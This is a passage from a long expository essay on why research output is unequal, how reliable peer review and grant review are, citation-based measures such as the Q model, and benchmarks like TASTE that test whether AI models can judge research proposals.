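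*William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a post on an ecology blog, describes the explanation that Shockley offered. To produce a paper, a researcher has to think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognize a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with changes. If p₁ to p₈ are the chances of getting past each of these hurdles, then

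rate of publication ∝ p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

A researcher who is 20 per cent better than average at all eight publishes 1.2⁸, or 4.3, times as much as the average. If the eight contributions were added instead of multiplied, the advantage would still be only 20 per cent. A researcher who is 20 per cent worse at all eight publishes 0.8⁸, or 0.17, times the average. The first publishes 26 times as much as the second, despite being only 1.5 times as good at each step. Someone who is 20 per cent better at seven steps but has a tenth of the average chance at the eighth publishes only about a third as much as the average.

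The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so the product of many independent factors tends towards a log-normal distribution.

The model produces a large gap only if average researchers often fail. If they got past each of the eight hurdles 90 per cent of the time, even a researcher who never failed would publish only 2.3 times as much. The spread also depends on how strongly the skills are correlated. If the eight skills are independent, only one person in 256 is above the median in all of them. Suppose that people typically differ by about 20 per cent at each step, so that the logarithm of each factor has a standard deviation of 0.2. The logarithm of the whole product then has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √8, or 0.57, if the skills are independent, and 0.2 × 8, or 1.6, if they are perfectly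 correlated.

Several readers of the blog post doubted that the model describes individual skill. A poor writer can find a co-author who writes well, so one person doesn't need every skill. Early success also brings money and attention, which lead to more success. This Matthew effect can produce a similarly lopsided distribution among people of equal ability. Log-normal publication counts therefore fit Shockley's model but don't confirm it. Zener (1968) tried to work out the number of factors from the exact shape of the distribution, but had to assume how each factor was distributed to get a unique answer.

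### The share of the top 1 per cent

The inequality of a log-normal distribution depends on a single number, σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of output. The top 1 per cent of people produce this share of the total:

share = Φ(σ − 2.326)

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below z, and 2.326 is the point that cuts off the top 1 per cent. Weighting each person by their output shifts the curve right by σ, so more of it lies beyond the cut-off. If σ is 0, everyone produces the same amount and the formula gives 1 per cent.

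| σ | Share of the top 1 per cent | 99th percentile as a multiple of the median | Best in 10,000 as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 9.2% | 10 | 41 |
| 2 | 37% | 105 | 1,700 |

In the example with eight skills, the top 1 per cent would produce about 4 per cent of the papers if the skills were independent and 23 per cent if they were perfectly correlated.

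The last column is much less certain than the others because it depends on the shape of the curve where data are scarce. A power law, another common model of unequal outcomes, has a tail that thins out more slowly than a log-normal's. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) notes that telling the two apart is notoriously difficult. A power law with the same median and 99th percentile as the log-normal with σ = 1 puts the best person in 10,000 at 158 times the median instead of 41. For the best person in a million, it gives about 2,400 times the median instead of 116. Even when data fix the 99th percentile fairly well, estimates of how far the best living practitioner is from the median may therefore be uncertain by a factor of twenty.

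### What the data look like

In *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd collected figures of this kind for people who make hiring and career decisions. The table shows some of their results. Y Combinator invests in young companies.

| Measure | People compared | Share of the top 1 per cent | 99th percentile as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
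| Founders' equity | Y Combinator start-ups | Over 80% | Not given |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list | Authors with at least six weeks | 46% | 26 |
| Citations over a career | Scientists with long careers | 7.2% | 7.5 |
| Papers over a career | Scientists with long careers | 4.0% | 3.8 |
| Output in jobs such as cook | Job applicants | 3.7% (should be 1.8%) | 1.7 |
| Output in jobs such as mail carrier | Job applicants | 3.0% (should be 1.5%) | 1.4 |

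The published shares of output for top workers in ordinary jobs are about twice as high as they should be. The top 1 per cent of cooks would have to average 3.7 times the mean to produce 3.7 per cent of the output, yet the same review puts even the best in 10,000 at 2.2 times the median. The corrected shares come from the review's own model of these jobs, which uses bell curves with standard deviations of 32 and 19 per cent of the mean. Daniel and Todd compare the 3.7 per cent for cooks with 4.0 per cent for scientists to argue that heavy-tailed and thin-tailed distributions can be almost the same in practice. After the correction, the top 1 per cent of scientists account for about twice as large a share of the papers as the top 1 per cent of cooks do of the cooking. The correction doesn't affect their other main point, that heavy-tailed distributions differ enormously, with top shares ranging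 from 4 per cent to over 80 per cent.

The figures for scientists come from curves fitted to the records of 2,887 physicists who had published regularly for at least 20 years, so they exclude everyone who left research early. More selective groups may be more unequal. Among scientists with roughly above-average citations for papers in *Nature*, the top 1 per cent have 26 per cent of the citations, with credit divided between co-authors. Daniel and Todd caution against comparing such figures directly, because they cover different populations. The gap also depends on the measure, even within one population. A physicist at the 99th percentile has 3.8 times the median number of papers and 7.5 times the median number of citations.

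### Past and predictable performance

All these figures describe ex post performance, which is what people turned out to achieve. Daniel and Todd distinguish this from ex ante performance, which is what one would have predicted from information available beforehand. If Y is the result and X is the predictor, ex ante performance is E[Y | X], the average result among people with the same value of X. In a lottery, winnings are extremely unequal ex post, but the ex ante prediction is proportional to the number of tickets a person holds, so it is the same for everyone with one ticket.

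A predictor can therefore be valid without predicting any extreme performance. In one of Daniel and Todd's examples, performance is intelligence multiplied by luck. Intelligence follows a bell curve, and luck is log-normal and independent of intelligence. Predicted performance is then intelligence multiplied by average luck, so it also follows a bell curve. If one person's intelligence is 30 per cent higher than another's, their predicted performance is also 30 per cent higher, even if luck makes the two people's actual results differ a hundredfold.

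In science, the truth is probably between these extremes. Suppose σ is 1, and ability and luck each account for half the variance in the logarithm of output. The 1 per cent who turned out to be the most productive made 9 per cent of the total, and the 99th percentile of output was ten times the median. Someone who knew everyone's ability exactly and chose the most able 1 per cent for the next round of work should expect them to produce only about 5 per cent of the total. Expected output at the 99th percentile of ability would be about five times the median.

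Daniel and Todd find evidence of large predictable differences in science. Each extra point at the International Mathematical Olympiad is associated with 4.5 per cent more citations in a later mathematical career. Compounded, a ten-point difference corresponds to 55 per cent more citations, and the full 42 points to about six times as many. Past citations also predict future citations and Nobel Prizes. Their best guess is that predictable performance is heavy-tailed in many complex tasks whose results can vary over several orders of magnitude. They call this debatable, and say that the review made them slightly less confident that very heavy tails are widespread. 80,000 Hours adds that predictions will usually be less heavy-tailed than past results. A forecaster who asks whether an AI is as good as the best scientist needs the gap that is predictable in advance, since luck in past work would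 not carry over to new work.

### Objections and replies

In a discussion of the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who works in finance objected to treating "heavy-tailed" as a yes-or-no label. Every log-normal distribution is heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense, but in the commenter's simulation the top 1 per cent had only 2.2 per cent of the total when the variance of the logarithm was 0.1. When two independent scores distributed like IQ were multiplied, the top 1 per cent had 1.6 per cent. So even if skills multiply and output is therefore log-normal, the top 1 per cent need not account for a large share of the total.

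Daniel and Todd accepted the mathematics and said they had tried to emphasize top shares for this reason. They still defended the term by comparing it to "exponential growth", a phrase that remains useful even though an exponential curve can look straight over a short range. But the term is of little use for comparing a median researcher with a top one unless it comes with a share or a multiple.

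Another commenter objected that early citations may predict later ones through accumulated fame instead of ability, because academics tend to cite papers that others have already cited. The reply was that a lucky early success should then raise citations of the same scientist's later papers, but an analysis of careers had not found this. Olympiad scores also predate any citations. The commenter agreed that talent matters, but guessed that for every academic at the top of a field there are at least ten similarly talented people who had bad luck early on. If so, having the best record in a field is weak evidence of having the most ability.

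The most popular objection concerned the bestseller figures. The top 1 per cent of authors in that sample stay on the list more than 25 times as long as the median author, but Khorton, a commenter, thought that these top authors and their marketing teams were only a little more talented and were competing in a winner-takes-most market. In such a market, small differences in performance bring very different rewards. Almost nobody buys the tenth-best economics textbook, for example. Landscaping is different, because a local company can do well without the world's best landscaper. Sherwin Rosen's 1981 paper "The Economics of Superstars" is the standard analysis of winner-takes-most markets.

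Daniel and Todd agreed that talent need not explain the whole difference, but pointed out that skills and luck can also produce heavy tails when they multiply together. They also defended their interest in outcomes, because someone trying to improve the world cares how much good is done, whether it comes from talent, resources or luck. A critic replied that people can control their output more easily than its outcome, and that the most cited scientist may add little more to knowledge than good colleagues do. The critic's point matters more for comparing abilities, while Daniel and Todd's matters more for predicting effects on the world.

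### How a few per cent becomes a hundredfold

Suppose two economics textbooks score 103 and 100 for quality. They cost the same, the publishers can print any number of copies, and each lecturer chooses one for a course. If a lecturer's impression of each book has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, about 99 per cent of lecturers will choose the better book, and it will sell about 100 times as many copies as the other. If the standard deviation is 10 points, only 58 per cent will choose the better book, and it will sell 1.4 times as many. The books differ in quality by 3 per cent in both cases. The sales ratio depends on how accurately lecturers judge quality, and the Matthew effect could enlarge it if later lecturers follow earlier ones.

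A landscaper who is 3 per cent better than a rival can't win 100 times the business, because one person can tend only so many gardens in a day. But athletes can win very unequal rewards, because everyone can watch the same champion. One commenter on Daniel and Todd's review mentioned gold medallists who beat a rival by 0.05 seconds, or 0.5 per cent of a ten-second race. Another doubted the world would be much different if the sprinter Usain Bolt had been 0.2 seconds slower.

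The same commenter drew a parallel with research, where being slightly ahead of a rival can bring far more citations. A scientist who publishes five days before a rival may receive most of the credit for a discovery that the world would have had five days later. With a lead of five years, the counterfactual impact could be large, but the citation counts may look the same.

Such markets could also make progress in AI look more sudden than it is. Suppose the best human's textbook scores 100. With the more accurate lecturers, an AI system's textbook that scored 97 would get about 1 per cent of sales, and a later system's textbook that scored 103 would get about 99 per cent. AI's share of sales would have risen about a hundredfold, although quality had risen by only 6 per cent.

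## Expert judgement and peer review of research

In the textbook example, sales depended on how accurately lecturers judged quality. Research careers depend on judges too. Researchers don't play matches that show who is better, so journals, conferences and funders ask other researchers to assess their work. AI developers now use the same kind of judgement to test whether models have research taste. Several large experiments have measured how much such judges agree.

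### From opinions to scores

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, is one example of the procedure. (Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences instead of in journals.) The organisers choose the reviewers, usually three or four per paper, and give them criteria. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) lists the 2014 criteria as technical quality, clarity, originality and significance. Each reviewer gave the paper a single score based on these criteria, from 1 (trivial, wrong or already known) to 10 (in the top 5 per cent of accepted papers). In other exercises, judges choose the better of two pieces of work.

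The organisers then have to combine scores from people who use the scale differently. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, modelled the score that reviewer j gave to paper i as

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij

Here f_i is the part of the score that all the paper's reviewers share, b_j is reviewer j's general strictness or generosity, and ε_ij is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Because each reviewer scores several papers, organisers can estimate and subtract b_j, but not ε_ij, which made up half of the remaining variation.

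Researchers usually measure agreement between reviewers by the reliability of a single reviewer, which here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the manuscripts. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, found an average reliability of 0.34 across 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts, so about a third of the variation came from the manuscripts and the rest from disagreement between reviewers. An average that gave large studies more weight was only 0.234. Larger studies tended to report less agreement, so the lower figure may be closer to the truth.

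The usual measure of agreement on yes-or-no recommendations is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Bornmann and colleagues put the average at 0.17. If two reviewers each accept a quarter of manuscripts at random, they will agree on 62.5 per cent of all manuscripts. With a kappa of 0.17, they would agree on about 69 per cent.

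### How many reviewers would be enough

Averaging several reviewers cancels out some of their individual opinions. If one reviewer has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviewers:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Solving for k gives the number of reviewers needed to reach a chosen reliability R:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

With r at 0.34 and R at 0.9, k is 0.9 × 0.66 / (0.34 × 0.1), or 17.5, so a journal would need 18 reviewers per manuscript. For *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews of grant applications in Norway. The table adds two funders from that paper.

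| Estimate | One reviewer | Average of three | Reviewers needed for 0.75 | Reviewers needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals, main estimate | 0.34 | 0.61 | 6 | 18 |
| Journals, large studies weighted more | 0.234 | 0.48 | 10 | 30 |
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.29 | 0.55 | 8 | 23 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.18 | 0.40 | 14 | 41 |

Researchers often call a reliability of 0.75 "good". None of the four Norwegian funders reached it with the three to five reviewers they used.

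The Foundation Dam's reviewers differed by an average of 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, less than any other funder's reviewers, but their reliability was the lowest. Hesselberg and colleagues explain that the foundation's scores covered the narrowest range, which lowers reliability, as it does when an elite group takes a test. If a reviewer with a reliability of 0.34 on ordinary manuscripts judged a group of excellent ones whose true quality had half the standard deviation, the reviewer's reliability would fall to 0.11, and the journal would need about 70 reviewers per manuscript to reach 0.9.

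The formula also assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. If all reviewers overrate fashionable methods, the average of 18 reviewers' scores will reliably measure a mixture of quality and fashion. In an example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees that accept papers according to how many references they list would agree perfectly and still choose the wrong papers.

Choosing better reviewers seems to reduce disagreement less than one might expect. In the Norwegian data, stable differences between reviewers, such as strictness, explained only 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. Reviewers whom the funders chose for their specialist knowledge disagreed roughly 15 per cent more than average, though they may have received the most difficult applications.

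### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of the papers submitted to NeurIPS to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version of this experiment from 2021, in which the committees didn't know that anyone else was judging the same papers.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
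|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

Other reviewers would therefore have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The 2014 figure is uncertain because each committee accepted only about 40 papers, and Cortes and Lawrence estimated that between 38 and 64 per cent of accepted papers would be accepted again. With the 2021 result, we can be much more confident that the share is near half. The 580 papers in the last column include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without them, the disagreement rate is 26.6 per cent, slightly above the 2014 rate.

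Many of the disagreements concerned borderline papers. The 2021 disagreement rate drops from 23 to 16 per cent if we count only disagreements in which neither committee marked its decision as narrow. After the organisers showed them the other committee's reviews, senior committee members called the paper borderline in 48 per cent of responses, stood by the original decision in 45 per cent and preferred the other committee's decision in only 7 per cent. But on 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite decisions. In some other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or close earlier work that the other had missed.

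The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. These correlations estimate the reliability of a whole committee's average, and the Spearman–Brown formula can convert them into the reliability of a single reviewer. With three reviewers per committee in 2014 and four in 2021, a single reviewer's reliability was 0.29 and 0.26, within the range that Bornmann and colleagues found for journals.

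Cortes and Lawrence's model of the 2014 scores suggested more agreement than this. After adjusting for how strict each reviewer was in general, it put the reliability of a single reviewer at 0.50, which they treat as matching the correlation of 0.55 between committees. By the Spearman–Brown formula, though, committees of three such reviewers should have had a correlation of about 0.75. One possible reason for the shortfall is that reviewers on the same committee read each other's comments and move their scores closer together. If so, a model based only on the final scores would overstate how much reviewers independently agree about quality. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) identifies the same problem in an analysis of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference.

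Huang estimates from public scores that two ICLR committees would have disagreed on 20 to 25 per cent of papers between 2017 and 2025. The rate did not clearly rise or fall, although submissions grew 24-fold. The true rate may be a little higher, because the main version of Huang's method gave 21.9 per cent when tested against NeurIPS 2021, where the rate was 26.6 per cent.

Careless reviewing can't fully explain the disagreement. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked authors who had submitted several papers together to rank those papers by scientific contribution. The co-authors disagreed about a third of the time, even though they knew the papers better than any reviewer could.

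### Scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the review scores with citations. To stop a few famous papers from dominating the result, they used the logarithm of the citation count. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared elsewhere, and found a correlation of 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

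They conclude that reviewers identified poor papers well but did badly at identifying good ones. Part of this difference arises because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores. If scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepts the top quarter, they vary only about two thirds as much among accepted papers as among rejected ones. This alone would reduce a correlation of 0.22 to about 0.15. The observed correlation for accepted papers, 0.05, is lower still, but the remaining gap is small enough that it could be due to chance.

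Reviewers' marks for whether a paper might have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16 with the later citations of accepted papers. Their confidence in their own reviews had a higher correlation, 0.25, perhaps because clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and also attract more citations. A forecaster can't use high review scores at this conference to identify the papers that would matter most. This doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong about quality, because the quality score was never meant to predict influence, and citations are a flawed measure of influence.

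### Good and very good

Beygelzimer and colleagues worked out how well the committees would have agreed if the conference had been more or less selective. The third column shows how far their disagreement was below the level expected by chance.

| Papers accepted | Share accepted | Improvement on chance | Accepted papers that the other committee would turn down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for a talk or spotlight | 3.1% | 8% | 89% |
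| All except borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 25% | 63% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 35% | 51% |
| Borderline rejections as well | 34.4% | 35% | 43% |

One committee chose 29 papers for a talk or spotlight and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random choices would have produced about one. Agreement inevitably falls somewhat as the threshold gets stricter, because there is less room for error. The committees' scores had a correlation of 0.59. If their judgements followed bell curves with that correlation, choosing the top 3.1 per cent would have given them about seven papers in common. Three is lower, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance, and the committees also considered which papers would interest a wide audience.

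In the full results, there were 347 cases where a committee accepted a paper without special honours, and in 51 per cent of them the other committee didn't accept the paper. The figure was 54 per cent for the 48 spotlights, so these papers were no more likely to be accepted by the other committee. The other committee did accept all six papers chosen for a talk, but it didn't choose any of them for a talk or a spotlight.

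The pattern looks even stronger among grant reviewers, but chance alone could produce a similar gap. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application 81 to 82 per cent of the time for poorer applications and only 33 to 35 per cent of the time for the best ones. Two reviewers who each approved a quarter of applications at random would agree with 75 per cent of each other's rejections and 25 per cent of each other's approvals. The reviewers' scores also differed more for the poorer applications, partly because those applications covered a wider range of the scale.

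Evidence about what grants produce comes mainly from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which gives each application a percentile score, with 0 the best. In an analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008, when an application's score was one standard deviation worse (about 10 points), its papers received about 15 per cent fewer citations. The analysis adjusted for the field, the year and the applicant's earlier record, so reviewers seem to have learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

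*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these grants, the scores explained about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity. When one grant from the more cited half was compared with one from the less cited half, the more cited grant had the better score only about 54 per cent of the time. Seventeen per cent of the grants with a perfect score of 0 produced no citations.

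Both results can be true because citations are heavy-tailed. A 15 per cent difference between averages is hard to see among individual grants whose citation counts differ many times over. A funder choosing among thousands of applications would gain from the scores, but someone comparing two good scientists would learn almost nothing from them. Fang and colleagues also found that grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the others, while scores from 3 to 20 made little difference. Reviewers may therefore recognise a few outstanding proposals even though they can't rank the other good ones. Since both analyses cover only funded grants, neither can show how well the NIH separates good proposals from bad.

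Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications in a simulation of the NIH process. They found no agreement about quality, and concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal. Individual reviewers scored consistently, but they differed in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*). All the applications were fairly strong, since the NIH had funded the better group immediately and the others after revision (Biocompare, *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*). The study is therefore good evidence about separating excellent proposals from good ones, but it provides little evidence about weak ones.

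Discussion increased agreement within panels, but different panels still did not agree with one another. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement in these simulated panels with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers before discussion. After discussion it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels, so one panel's consensus gave no information about another's.

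### TASTE: can AI judge research proposals?

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme published *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of whether AI models can judge research proposals as experienced researchers do. They chose AI safety research because many of its questions have no answer that anyone can check. They had Claude Opus 4.6 infer the questions that might have motivated 93 proposals by human researchers, then added some questions of their own, for a final set of 45. The same model then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in total.

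Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the new proposals, with four assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion. Agreement by chance would be 50 per cent.

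| Stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Across all judgements, the table shows that agreement with outsiders fell slightly after discussion, much as it did between the NIH panels. It rose only among confident judgements, from 59 to 68 per cent, and those figures rest on 76 and 65 comparisons, too few to exclude chance. Baig and colleagues emphasise a larger rise, from 53 to 68 per cent, but it compares all judgements before discussion with only the confident ones after it. Discussion may help people to recognise which of their opinions others would share, but a larger sample is needed to confirm this.

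The team also recorded the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct such mistakes. More careful reading wouldn't remove the disagreements that came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave (23 per cent) or from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count (21 per cent).

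For the final test, the team kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after discussion. The team treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. It also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

To estimate human performance, the team randomly drew a score for each proposal from the researchers in the other pair and checked which proposal had the higher score. This matched the correct answer 77 per cent of the time across the 85 pairs of proposals without ties. A stricter method, which uses only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83 per cent but covers just 50 pairs.

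The best of the models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, and the others scored as low as about 41 per cent. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 points, so nearly all the models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it could reason for longer. It scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60 per cent, it scored only about 25 per cent on the 18 pairs whose proposals came from the same question. The models tended to favour proposals that answered the question closely, although the instructions told judges not to do this. Hiding the question improved their results on these same-question pairs by 17 points.

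The comparison between 60 and 77 per cent also favours the humans. They had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model worked alone, and the team kept only the judgements that a human was confident about. Researchers working alone agreed with each other 53 per cent of the time on a broader set of pairs. But the humans had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and some judged proposals outside their speciality. TASTE therefore compares models with the quick opinions of a few working researchers. It wasn't designed to measure the research taste of the best people in the field.

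### A system better than its judges

A test like TASTE gives credit for agreeing with its judges, which limits what it can show about a system whose judgement is better than theirs. Suppose that one proposal in every pair really is better and that each judge identifies it with probability q, independently of the others. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

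If agreement is 77 per cent, q is about 0.87. A system that was always right would score only 87 per cent, because 13 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong. A system no better than a single judge would score 77 per cent. The gap between a competent researcher and perfect judgement is therefore 10 points on the test, about the same as the uncertainty in one model's score.

A score above 87 per cent would be hard to interpret, because a system could reach it only by reproducing some of the judges' mistakes. Such a system might have learned the judges' habits without having better judgement than theirs. A system that perfectly imitated the researchers who wrote the answer key would score 100 per cent.

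The range shrinks as judges agree less. At 53 per cent agreement, under the same assumptions, a judge is right only 62 per cent of the time, and perfect judgement would score the same. Excellent proposals are probably closer to this case, since evidence from NeurIPS and the NIH suggests that agreement on the best work is low.

Using more judges for each pair would help if their errors were independent. The majority of five judges who are each right 87 per cent of the time would be right 98 per cent of the time. A perfect system would then agree with the majority 98 per cent of the time, and a single judge about 85 per cent. But if all the judges undervalue a new approach, as the journal that called Karikó and Weissman's discovery "incremental" did, a system that saw its value would be marked wrong. Adding more judges of the same kind would only make the wrong answer look more certain. The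 only way to discover such shared errors is to carry out the research, or to ask experts to compare discoveries after their consequences are known.

### AI-written papers

AI systems can also write papers for peer review. In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its system The AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' consent. Yamada, Lange and colleagues report in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) that one paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and that the company withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference, so this was a modest achievement.

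The unreliability of review also makes a single acceptance weak evidence of skill. At NeurIPS in 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had a 15 per cent chance of being accepted by the other. An author who submitted 20 such papers could expect about three acceptances. Human authors rarely have so many papers to submit, but an AI system can write them quickly. Anyone who claims that an AI has passed peer review should therefore report how many papers the AI submitted and how selective the venue was.

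Reviewers use AI too. Huang cites an estimate that language models had substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the review text at four conferences in 2023 and 2024. When reviewers rely on the same few models, their errors are less likely to be independent, and the Spearman–Brown formula will overstate the gain from adding another review.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules in response to AI-written papers. The programme committee's reason, given in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), is that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Authors may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. Even with the limit, the public list contained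 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 in previous years.

The videos test whether the authors understand their paper, which reviewers used to infer from the paper itself. Computers can now check many of the proofs, so reviewers can spend more time judging whether a result is important, which they may find harder to agree on. When the two NeurIPS committees of 2014 judged whether papers might have a major impact, their answers had a correlation of only 0.27, about half that of their quality scores.

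## Judging research in retrospect

Retrospective assessment means judging research by its later record, including whether other researchers built on it and how prize committees and historians regarded it. The judges don't have to guess whether a result will turn out to be important, as a reviewer of new work does, but they may have to wait decades for the evidence.

### Citation counts

Citation counts, like Melville's sales figures, are very reliable. Raw totals are still misleading, for reasons that Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, set out. Papers collect citations at different speeds, and the average number varies between years and between fields. Sinatra and colleagues deal with the first problem by counting the citations each paper has after ten years. The usual solution to the other two is to divide by an average:

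normalised score = citations after ten years / average for papers from the same field and year

A normalised citation score divides a paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A paper with 30 citations in a field that averages 10 scores 3. A paper with 12 citations in a field that averages 3 scores 4, so it stands out more in its field despite having fewer citations. The score depends on how fields are defined. If the first paper were assigned to a neighbouring field that averages 30, its score would fall to 1. Normalisation also gives every field and year an average score of 1, so the scores can't show whether one field or decade produced better work than another.

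### The Q model: a personal factor times luck

Sinatra and colleagues used ten-year citation counts to separate luck from what a scientist consistently contributes. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists who published regularly in the *Physical Review* journals, the same sample Daniel and Todd used for their figures on scientists.

Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of that person's papers, from first to last. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn for work he published after Yale forced him to retire. Most physicists publish their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but shuffling each person's papers at random leaves this pattern unchanged. The pattern therefore reflects how many papers physicists publish at each stage of their careers, and isn't evidence that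 their papers get better or worse.

Luck alone doesn't fit the data, because physicists with equally many papers differ consistently in how often others cite them. Sinatra and colleagues therefore propose

c = Q × p

Here c is a paper's citations after ten years, Q is a constant for each scientist, and p is the potential of the project, which everyone draws from the same distribution. With enough papers, one can estimate Q as

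Q = e^(average of ln c − 0.92)

where 0.92 is the average of ln p. The logarithms stop one famous paper from dominating the estimate. The table applies the formula to two invented scientists with five papers each.

| | Scientist A | Scientist B |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of each paper | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 400 |
| Total citations | 100 | 416 |
| Average of ln c | 3.00 | 2.31 |
| Q | 8.0 | 4.0 |

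B has four times as many citations as A but half the Q, because the model treats B's famous paper mostly as luck.

Two of the real physicists had about 100 papers each and Qs of 9.99 and 1.49. Under the fitted model, half of the first physicist's papers would have more than 25 citations after ten years, compared with fewer than 4 for the second. Writing more papers helps people with a low Q very little. With 100 papers, a physicist with a Q of 10 can expect about 250 citations for the best one, and a physicist with a Q of 1.2 can expect about 30. Doubling the number of papers would add more than 50 citations to the 250 but only 7 to the 30.

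The variance of ln Q is 0.21 and that of ln p is 0.93, so differences between people account for only about 18 per cent of the variation between papers. A single paper therefore measures Q with a reliability of 0.18, and by the Spearman–Brown formula it takes 40 papers to reach 0.9. Even then, the estimates for two physicists would have to differ by about 50 per cent before chance became an unlikely explanation, which seriously limits any attempt to rank the best few people in a field.

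Personal differences between scientists, as measured by Q, explain only part of the gap in their citations. A physicist at the 99th percentile of Q has 2.9 times the median Q. The corresponding ratio for total citations is higher, at 7.5, because totals also depend on luck and on how many papers a person writes.

Q has some predictive value. Ranking the physicists by Q picks out Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, by their most cited paper or by their h-index (the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each). Ranking them by number of papers does worst. Q is also fairly stable over a career. Sinatra and colleagues compared Q in the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, and for 95 per cent of them the difference was within the range expected by chance.

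The model cannot predict which paper will succeed or when. It also doesn't explain why Q differs between scientists, though Sinatra and colleagues say that education, institution, gender or the size of the field may contribute. Finally, it can't separate research taste from other skills. It assumes that a scientist picks projects at random and multiplies each one's potential by Q, but citation counts would look the same if a high Q came from picking better projects.

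### Papers recognised decades late

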